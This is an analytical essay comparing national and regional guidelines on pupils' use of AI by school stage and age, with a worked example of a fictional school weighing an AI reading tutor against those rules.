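Brazil's binding rules set different limits for four school stages. Conselho Nacional de Educação's *Ata nº 32, de 22 de outubro de 2025* (2025), the minutes of a committee meeting held before the council wrote the rules, records that councillor Antonio Cesar Russi Callegari praised documents UNESCO had presented and suggested using them to guide the committee's text. The minutes also record that the education ministry was consulting the public on its own guidance on responsible AI use until 29 October.

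The education minister confirmed the council's September text in November, after some changes. Bahia Notícias' *MEC valida diretrizes sobre IA na educação* and NovoEste's *MEC aprova diretrizes para uso de IA em cada etapa da educação* (2026), which reprints a report by the state agency Agência Brasil, give the confirmed version's limits for each stage.

| Stage | Usual age | Use by pupils |
|---|---|---|
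| Preschool | 4–5 | None, even with a teacher |
| Years 1–5 | 6–10 | No direct, autonomous, individual or unsupervised access; AI only in activities that a teacher plans and leads; generative and conversational AI not recommended even then |
| Years 6–9 | 11–14 | Only in teaching activities led by a professional |
| Upper secondary | 15–17 | No restriction by stage, but the rules recommend using AI only as a teaching resource |

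Preschool teachers may still use AI to plan activities and as an accessibility tool.

Press accounts disagree about what the rule allows in years 1 to 5. Correio do Povo's *MEC aprova regra que define a partir de qual idade alunos podem* reports that these children may not interact with generative or conversational AI even under supervision. Bahia Notícias mentions only the ban on direct or unsupervised access. Agência Brasil reports a recommendation against generative and conversational AI in these years, even with a teacher, but adds that pupils may use AI systems in activities that a teacher plans and leads. Correio do Povo seems to have reported this recommendation as a ban. If Agência Brasil is right, a teacher who lets year 4 pupils question a chatbot on the classroom screen is going against official advice but not breaking the rule.

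The ban that Bahia Notícias reports covers access that is direct, autonomous, individual *or* unsupervised, so it may be stricter than headlines about "unsupervised" use suggest. If each word counts separately, the ban would apply to a nine-year-old using her own tablet even with her teacher standing next to her. The council may instead have meant the four words together to describe a child left alone with a chatbot. To be safe, schools can use a shared screen.

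The rules for the youngest children also seem to have become stricter during the autumn. g1's *CNE proíbe uso de IA para corrigir redações e provas dissertativas* (2026), which describes the council's September version, gives one rule for preschool and years 1 to 5, allowing supervised activities, and doesn't mention the advice against chatbots. Either the council and the ministry added the stricter points later, or g1 simplified the text.

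According to g1, the rule for young children covers "predictive or adaptive" systems as well as generative ones. Adaptive software includes programs that choose a child's next maths exercise, so a rule that parents might read as a ban on chatbots would also stop a seven-year-old from using such a program alone. The main trial with primary pupils found a small gain from one of these programs. Denmark's recommendations and the Emirati ban cover only generative AI.

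### Essay marking and the starting date

Accounts of the rule on using AI to mark essays differ mainly because the rule changed. In September, g1 reported that AI could not mark essays or long written answers at any stage of education, or even suggest a grade to the teacher. Diário do Nordeste's *Como proibição de IA para corrigir redações e provas deve impactar escolas* (2026) reported the same rule six days later. The council and the ministry then debated the point. The confirmed version lets AI help mark essays, but only as a complement, and a teacher must give the final grade.

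The September version did not allow a teacher to ask a chatbot whether an essay deserved a 6 or a 7. Now she apparently can, as long as she decides the grade herself, but she could accept the suggested 7 without reading the essay. For multiple-choice tests, the September text required a documented human check and ruled out just clicking "approve". The confirmed rules class automatic marking as high-risk, which brings an impact assessment, audits and a right to contest the result, which a pupil could use to ask who read her essay.

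Celso Niskier, one of the two council members who drafted the text, told the news agency Folhapress, in a report republished by Bahia Notícias, that automatic essay marking was the most sensitive point and likely to change again. Ceará's private schools' union had declined to comment in September because the rules weren't yet in the official gazette. Its caution was sensible, since that version never took effect and any school that scrapped its marking software that week did so unnecessarily.

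The minister's confirmation takes effect only on publication (Conselho Nacional de Educação, 2026), which Bahia Notícias expected on 11 November 2026. The prohibitions apply from the publication date, and the 12-month period for changing policies and contracts starts then too. If a school has a three-year contract for a tutoring program that six-year-olds use alone, it should stop that use from that date but has until about November 2027 to renegotiate the contract.

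Some practices are prohibited at every age, including emotion recognition, continuous biometric surveillance and social scoring. Schools also may not let outside companies train AI models on children's work, even with permission. Niskier says no school has to use AI.

### China limits open-ended tools

The 2025 guide from the Chinese Ministry of Education also distinguishes between school stages, but its limits for young pupils depend on the kind of tool. Primary school pupils should not use "open-type" content generation on their own, though teachers may use it as a classroom aid. "Open-type" presumably refers to chatbots or image generators that accept any request. In middle school (grades 7 to 9), pupils may explore the logic of AI-generated content "to a moderate extent", for example by checking whether a chatbot's argument holds together. In high school (grades 10 to 12), they may do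 exploratory learning that draws on how the technology works.

The limit for primary schools still allows tools with a narrower purpose. For example, the guide suggests that younger pupils use AI picture-book generators to talk with characters from traditional and revolutionary culture. Brazil's rules would advise against this for a seven-year-old, because the characters are conversational AI.

The two countries differ even more on using AI to deal with pupils' emotions. The Chinese guide suggests that pupils confide in an AI assistant about worries such as learning anxiety, with guidance from teachers and parents, and that schools analyse data on pupils' behaviour to warn of psychological crises. It doesn't set a minimum school stage for either use. Brazil bans software that infers emotions in schools outright, so a tool that guesses a pupil's state of mind from her behaviour could follow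 the Chinese guide but be illegal in Brazil.

Education authorities in China should also keep a "whitelist" of tools that schools may use. A whitelist is easier to enforce than a rule about independence, but it doesn't cover a tool's settings.

### Thirteen as a threshold

UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI asks governments to set a minimum age for independent conversations with chatbots, and suggests at least 13. The number comes from a US data protection law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Rather than seek consent, many online services set a minimum age of 13, which was also the minimum in ChatGPT's terms when UNESCO wrote its guidance.

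UNESCO notes that many commentators consider 13 too young and would prefer 16. The GDPR lets children consent for themselves to an online service's use of their data from age 16, although countries may lower this to 13. None of these ages comes from research on how children learn.

The Emirati ban uses the same age as UNESCO's limit but restricts more classroom use. UNESCO's limit applies to independent conversations, so a ten-year-old could still question a chatbot with her teacher. The Emirati ban covers generative AI for pupils under 13, apparently even with a teacher present. However, it applies in schools, whereas UNESCO also wants governments to address use at home by making suppliers responsible for checking ages and parents responsible for monitoring their children's conversations.

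### France, Norway and Denmark

France's education ministry set its limits by school year in a 2025 framework. Primary pupils learn about AI without using generative tools themselves. From *quatrième*, the third year of lower secondary school (age 13 or 14), pupils may use generative AI in class if the teacher supervises and explains it. In upper secondary school they may work with it more independently, on tasks the teacher has defined.

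Norway's near-ban runs to the end of grade 7, at about 13. Unlike UNESCO's threshold, it rests on a concern about learning.

The Danish agency's recommendations for primary and lower secondary schools set no age limit. According to Eurydice, they are meant to encourage schools to support learning with generative AI and to teach pupils to reflect critically on it. Teachers should discuss with pupils when and how they can use it in each subject. Two Danish schools could therefore make opposite decisions about seven-year-olds while both following the recommendations.

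The table shows what pupils of four ages may do with a chatbot at school.

| Place | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 14 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Only with a teacher, and not recommended | Only with a teacher | Only with a teacher | Allowed |
| China | Not alone | Not alone in primary school; some analysis of AI content in middle school | Some analysis of AI content | Exploratory learning |
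| United Arab Emirates | Banned | Banned | Allowed outside formal assessments | Allowed outside formal assessments |
| France | No hands-on use | No hands-on use | In class with a teacher | More independent use |
| Norway | Mostly kept out | Mostly kept out | Outside the near-ban | Outside the near-ban |
| Denmark | School decides | School decides | School decides | Mostly outside the recommendations |

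The national rules differ most clearly on 12-year-olds. In Brazil, a 12-year-old may ask a chatbot questions in a teacher-led lesson. The same pupil would have to wait a year or two in France, and until turning 13 in the United Arab Emirates. At 16, the national rules mostly let pupils use AI, with conditions on assessment.

### Pauses in the United States

American state guidance rarely sets a minimum age for using AI. The closest thing to a national age limit is COPPA, which requires companies to get parental consent before collecting children's data but doesn't restrict pupils' use of AI. Schools can often consent in place of parents when a company collects the data only for educational purposes, so the law doesn't stop ten-year-olds from using AI in class.

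Some states assume that young pupils will use AI. The Illinois exercise with an AI writing helper for grades 3 to 5 would go against national guidance in Norway or France.

Parents who object have turned to school districts, which choose most of the software used in American classes. The clearest result so far is the one-year pause in New York City, the country's largest district. It covers children up to about 14, a higher age limit than in Brazil's strictest rules.

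A pause is easier to adopt than a permanent limit because a district doesn't have to claim that AI is harmful at a particular age. When the year ends, New York City will have to decide whether to resume AI use or continue the pause, and it will need a reason for either choice.

### Which reasons have evidence behind them

Ministries that limit AI by age mostly want to protect early skills. Experiments show that pupils can learn less when a chatbot gives them answers, but the Turkish pupils whose exam marks fell were in grades 9 to 11. Brazil, China and France all give older pupils more freedom, so the strictest rules apply to the ages with the least evidence, and the limits for children under 11 are a precaution.

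Brazil's reason for the preschool ban is that children of 4 and 5 develop mainly through human contact, emotional bonds and concrete experience. That is a good argument against an hour a day with a chatbot, but it is less useful for judging whether one AI-generated story, read aloud to the group, would do any harm. For the later stages, Jornal do Commercio's *Conselho Nacional de Educação proíbe uso autônomo de IA por alunos* (2026) reports that the reason is to introduce AI into teaching gradually as pupils' digital literacy develops.

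Data protection law explains the age limit of 13 better than research does. Consed, the association of Brazil's state education secretaries, lists the country's 2018 data protection law and a 2025 statute on children's online safety among the laws that support the use of AI in schools. Such laws are a strong reason to keep young children from opening their own accounts, but a weak reason to ban a chatbot on a shared screen, because the teacher can use her own account and leave out the children's names.

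Supervision is the most practical argument for a limit. If 28 pupils each send a chatbot one message every two minutes for 20 minutes, they receive 280 answers. A teacher who spent five seconds on each would need more than 23 minutes, longer than the activity itself, and couldn't help anyone in the meantime. With one conversation on a shared screen, the class might see ten answers and could discuss each of them. This argument supports restricting individual devices more than it supports a particular age limit, although a 15-year-old is more likely than a seven-year-old to notice a bad answer.

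A school can teach about chatbots even if its pupils are banned from using them, so strict limits do not have to prevent the early AI literacy that their opponents say children need. According to g1, Brazil's rules bring AI into the curriculum progressively, including how it works, how to check sources and how technological help differs from a pupil's own work. The Russian ministry's exercise, in which pupils look for the mistake in an AI's answer, can also be done on paper. Supporters of early use could reply that children learn to judge a tool by using it. They may be right, but for young children this is as much a guess as the fear that using AI will make them lose skills.

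The evidence on equal access is mixed. Maths-Whizz helped poorer children most, while the Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone helped pupils who were already good at maths. A ban in schools could therefore widen the achievement gap if richer families buy good tutoring software, or narrow it if the software mostly helps strong pupils.

The case is clearer for disabled pupils. A deaf child may need live captions to follow a lesson, and captioning software now often contains AI. Brazil's September text allowed transcription, captions and screen reading within its data protection rules, and the Chinese guide encourages similar uses. Any ban by age needs an exception like this, or it will exclude children it was not meant to restrict.

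A school ban also does not stop pupils from using AI at home. There is good evidence that older pupils use chatbots without their school's involvement. In a survey by Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre on internet use, only 32% of upper-secondary pupils said that their school had given them any guidance. This is a reason to teach teenagers how to use AI, but it applies much less to six-year-olds, whose parents usually control their devices.

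Homework can undermine a school's ban on chatbots for pupils of about 9 to 12. If a school keeps chatbots out of lessons but gives marks for worksheets done at home, it rewards chatbot use that it cannot supervise. Pupils could do that work, such as fractions exercises, in class instead. Of the measures discussed here, only UNESCO's proposed age checks by suppliers would directly restrict a child's use at home. UNESCO itself questions whether self-reported ages are good enough, since a ten-year-old can enter a false year of birth.

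## One primary school's decision tested against the guidelines

A primary school has two classes of 25 eight-year-olds, and the head teacher wants to buy an AI reading tutor. Each child would read aloud to a tablet through a headset for 15 minutes, three times a week. The tutor counts the reading errors it detects, gives a score out of 100, generates the next text at the level it estimates is right, and adds a comment. The school and the product are fictional, but a real school would have to answer the same questions before buying.

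Which guidelines apply can depend on whether the tutor writes the next text or chooses it from a library of existing stories. UNESCO's 2023 guidance, China's 2025 guide and England's standards cover generative AI, so they would probably not apply to a tutor that chose existing stories, even if it scored the children in exactly the same way. The EU's AI Act, Brazil's rules and the Illinois guidance cover both versions. The table assumes that the tutor writes its own texts, so all six apply.

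"Other law" means the document leaves the matter to another law, usually on data protection. "Blank" means the document gives no answer. The EU column combines the Commission's 2026 guidelines with the AI Act. The Brazilian column is based on government and press accounts, and the Illinois column on the 50-question FAQ at the front of the 408-page guidance, so blanks in these two columns are less certain.

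| Question | EU | UNESCO | Brazil | China | England | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May eight-year-olds use it? | Yes, no age limit | Not for independent conversations | Only in activities a teacher leads; generative AI not recommended | Not alone if it is open-ended | If the supplier's age range covers them | District decides |
| What evidence comes first? | Pilot | Proof that it works for the age and ability | Blank | Place on the authority's whitelist | "Robust" evidence for the supplier's claims | Pilot with success criteria |
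| What must the child be told? | That it is an AI; other law for data | What data it collects and why | Blank; families learn the purpose | Other law | Age-appropriate privacy notice | Blank; district keeps information on approved tools |
| May parents refuse? | Opt-out "when appropriate"; other law | Blank; raises consent as a problem | Other law | Other law | Other law | District's consent routines; other law |
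| May the score count? | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | A person stays accountable for high-stakes decisions | Yes, if a person decides | As an aid to the teacher | Blank | Not by itself in high-stakes decisions |
| What must the supplier hand over? | Documentation; instructions for use from December 2027 | Training data and methods, to public authorities | Blank; school checks its data handling | Blank for schools | Purpose, ages, evidence, child-development plan | Contract and data terms, for review |
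| Who answers for a wrong score? | School explains its decision, from December 2027 | Supplier takes complaints; blank on scores | Teacher and school; right to contest | Blank | Blank; complaints route for safety issues | District names a contact; blank on appeal |
| Who checks a year later? | School and supplier, from December 2027 | Blank | School tracks errors; no date | Authority keeps the whitelist; no date | Supplier, on its own dates | District, at renewal |

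### Contradictions

The documents differ most on the headsets. The EU and English guidelines do not prohibit an eight-year-old from reading alone to a tablet. In Brazil, Bahia Notícias reports a ban on direct, individual or unsupervised access that covers her school year. A teacher could sit beside each child instead, but with 25 children reading for 45 minutes a week, this would take 18 hours and 45 minutes of the teacher's time each week.

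She could also put one text on a shared screen and let the children take turns. That might be a good lesson, but the tutor would then score the group, which would not help in choosing one child's next book. Brazil's rule therefore blocks the product's main function, although it does not mention reading tutors. Because this tutor writes its own texts, the advice against generative AI in years 1 to 5, described by NovoEste, also applies to it.

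UNESCO's minimum age of 13 applies to independent conversations with AI. It does not cover a tutor that only marks words as right or wrong, but it probably covers one that asks the child questions about a story, such as why the fox ran away. The supplier can quickly add such questions, which would probably bring the tutor under the age limit.

Brazil and the EU also differ on when the tutor becomes high-risk. The version of Brazil's rules that g1 described in September has four risk levels. Systems that follow pupils, recommend academic steps or interact with them continuously need extra care, while those that affect assessment are high-risk. The tutor would need only extra care if it just picked the next story, but would become high-risk once the teacher put its scores in the school report. Under the AI Act, picking the next story is probably enough to make it high-risk, as it is for Emma's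 tutoring system. Keeping the scores out of school reports would therefore lower the tutor's risk level in Brazil but probably not in the EU.

The supplier might also offer a setting that detects frustration in a child's voice and switches to an easier story. The EU and Brazil ban such emotion recognition in schools, but China's guide seems to allow it. A head teacher in the EU should therefore ask the supplier to remove the setting, and a chain of international schools could not use it everywhere. For AI in pupil services such as counselling, the FAQ of the Illinois State Board of Education calls for risk levels, safety and fairness reviews, and human oversight.

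### What other laws settle

Most of the documents leave parental refusal to data protection law, which gives parents more rights than the guidelines suggest. When a state school in the EU or the UK processes data as part of its public task, a parent can object, and the school must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires a parent's consent to process the data of children under 14. Brazil has a data protection law and a statute on children's online safety. American schools can often consent in the parents' place, so a mother in Illinois depends more on her district's routines.

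These laws protect children's data but have little to do with how children learn to read. Suppose one father objects because the supplier stores his son's voice, while another objects because he wants his daughter to read to a person. The first father has a legal argument, but the second is objecting to the way his daughter is taught, and his objection would be just as strong if the supplier deleted every recording immediately. The Commission's question about opting out comes closest to addressing his objection.

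Correcting a score raises the same difficulty. European data protection law lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected. A mother could argue that 41 out of 100 is inaccurate because her daughter reads well. The school could reply that the record is correct because 41 is what the program calculated. Data protection law was not written to decide how well a child reads, but a teacher could find out in five minutes by having her read from a book.

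### Questions nobody answers

UNESCO wants learners to know what data a system collects, and England's standards call for notices in age-appropriate language, but none of the six documents gives the school wording to use with an eight-year-old. The teacher could tell her class: "This is a computer program, not a person. It listens to you read, and sometimes it hears a word wrong. I decide which book you read next. If you don't want to read to it, you can read to me."

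The school can make the promises in the last two sentences only if it has settled who decides and whether children may refuse. The documents have no clear rule for a child who doesn't want to talk to a tablet. The Alberta team added "assent" to its keywords for this reason in 2021. Offering an alternative need not take much time. If four children in a class prefer the teacher and each reads to her for five minutes three times a week, that takes an hour a week.

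The blank on wrong scores matters more, because speech software can make mistakes that fall on the same children every time. Suppose the tutor mishears 4% of correctly read words for most children and 10% for children with an accent that was rare in its training recordings. Amina, who has such an accent, and a classmate each read a 150-word text with 5 real mistakes:

- classmate: 5 + 4% of 145 ≈ 11 counted mistakes
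- Amina: 5 + 10% of 145 ≈ 20 counted mistakes

If the tutor switches to an easier text after 15 mistakes, only Amina is given the easier text, although the two children read equally well. If 10 of the school's 50 pupils have Amina's accent, the average error rate is 5.2%, and the supplier can truthfully advertise that the tutor recognises about 95% of words correctly.

The Illinois FAQ answers this best. It says districts should regularly review results for subgroups of pupils, look for patterns in the errors, and share their findings and any changes they make with the people affected. Under Brazil's reported rules, schools should also watch for errors and bias in automatic marking. But a school needs recordings for such a check. If the supplier hasn't deleted them, a teacher could listen again to ten, five from each group, in about 20 minutes.

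Privacy rules, by contrast, favour keeping less data. Under Brazil's rules, schools should avoid collecting unnecessary data on young children but also keep records that show how marking was done. The Illinois board wants districts to settle in advance who owns the data and for how long. None of the guidelines proposes a retention period. Four weeks would give parents time to hear about a score and question it, while preventing the supplier from building an archive of children's voices.

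Brazil is also the only one of the six with a reported right to have a result reviewed. Whether this would help Amina is less clear, because the accounts describe rules for essays and multiple-choice tests, and reading aloud is neither. They also describe a ban on decisions that software makes alone and that have a relevant impact on a pupil's education. The Illinois board similarly wants districts to ban high-stakes decisions that are mostly or fully automated and lack documented human deliberation.

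Neither summary settles whether a lower reading group counts. A head teacher may see it as minor and easy to change next month, but a child who spends a term on easier texts meets fewer difficult words, which could lower her next score for reasons unrelated to her accent. None of the documents covers how a school should make up for that after it finds the mistake.

The check a year later has similar gaps. Before a pilot starts, Illinois districts should define success and the events that would end the pilot. They should also check the tool again when they renew it. With a three-year contract, the renewal check would come when Amina is eleven. The FAQ also calls for regular monitoring before then but leaves the interval to the district. If the supplier replaces its speech software in February, the results of an autumn pilot come from a version the school no longer uses. The school could use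 the contract to require a new check every June and after any change to the speech software.

### Does guidance reach schools?

Even a complete document would help the head teacher only if she knew about it. The best recent figures come from the United States. Memon and colleagues describe a mid-2023 survey of 102 high-school principals and university provosts. Most of the institutions had no guidelines for using AI responsibly, and existing policies dealt mainly with plagiarism.

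In the 2026 Gallup and Walton Family Foundation surveys, 59% of educators used AI for work and 18% had formal guidance. Even if everyone with guidance used AI, 41% of educators were using it without guidance, which is more than two-thirds of users. This is a rough estimate because the two percentages may come from different questionnaires.

The Common Sense Media survey of teenagers suggests that rules reach pupils more easily than explanations. In the survey, 35% did not understand their school's rules, and 73% had missed important conversations about AI with their teachers. If the other 65% did understand the rules, at least 38% of the teenagers understood them without having had those conversations. Pupils can learn from a poster that chatbots are not allowed in tests, but they are less likely to learn from it why a chatbot's answer might be wrong.

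In Brazil, only 19% of pupils in years 1 to 9 had received guidance on generative AI from their school, compared with 32% in upper secondary, according to the Cetic.br survey reported in *Modelos de Linguagem de Grande Escala* (Altmann, Jardim and colleagues, 2026). The survey dates from 2024, before the national rules, so it provides a baseline but doesn't show whether the rules work.

The same data raise doubts about how schools will carry out the rules, which depend on a teacher leading every AI activity for eight-year-olds. According to Altmann and colleagues, 54% of teachers had some training on digital technology in the previous year, and 59% of these covered AI in education, so only about a third of all teachers had training that covered AI. In municipal schools, the share with technology training fell from 62% in 2021 to 43% in 2024. Agência Gov reports that the new rules add digital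 literacy to teacher-training degrees. This will help future teachers more than those already teaching.

Equipment also limits how schools can use the reading tutor. Municipal schools with devices have about one for every ten pupils, so a class of 25 would share two or three tablets. A monitoring programme found that only 3,640 of the 32,379 schools it measured had the recommended internet speed of 1 megabit per second per pupil. Many Brazilian schools would therefore end up using the tutor in groups regardless of the rules.

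The UK evidence comes from testimony to the House of Commons Education Committee, which heard in September 2026 that school leaders were struggling to respond to the rapid growth of AI, according to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026). England had updated its product standards eight months earlier. Those standards mostly cover what developers should build, so a head teacher could read all of them and still not know what to do when a parent disputes a reading score.

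These figures don't cover eight-year-olds or their parents. Families need to know about an opt-out to use it, and the surveys don't measure how many have heard of one.

### Is silence a fault?

There is a good case for guidelines that leave details open. The Illinois board doesn't assume that all its districts are at the same point, and a district with its own data staff can reasonably work differently from a school with four teachers. Agencies can also revise guidance quickly, and Memon and colleagues add that American states can serve as "laboratories of democracy", trying different approaches and learning from each other. Brazil showed the risk of setting precise rules early in 2026, when its ban on AI in essay marking lasted about ten weeks and never took effect. A ministry that had fixed an error limit for speech software in 2023 would probably have to revise it by now.

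However, questions left open usually get settled without anyone deciding them. If nobody decides how long to keep the recordings, the supplier's default setting applies. If nobody decides whether teachers may use the scores to set reading groups, a busy teacher with 25 scores on her screen will probably do so. Children at one school may then be able to refuse while children at a school in the next street can't, though neither school intended this. The comparison with laboratories also assumes that somebody records the results, but fewer than half of the American state documents commit to a regular review even of their own text.

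Guidelines have much better reason to leave some of these questions open than others. How long children should read to the tutor, in which lessons, and how to explain it to them all depend on what the teacher knows about her class, but refusal, appeal and a review date don't. A wrong score harms a child in the same way in Chicago and in São Paulo. The teacher's knowledge of her class is a reason to give her the final say over the score, and a ministry can do that in one sentence.

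Some schools would find even that a burden, because a small staff doesn't have time for appeals. A ministry could meet this objection with default answers that apply unless a school writes its own. The default could be that a parent who disputes a score gets a teacher's own assessment within two weeks.

The head teacher can write to parents without waiting for the ministry. She can tell them that the tutor's score will not decide reading groups, that any child may read to a teacher instead, and that the supplier will delete recordings after four weeks. She can also name the deputy head as the person who deals with disputed scores, and explain that teachers will listen to a sample of recordings in June and decide whether to keep the tutor. In Brazil she would also have to give up the headsets.
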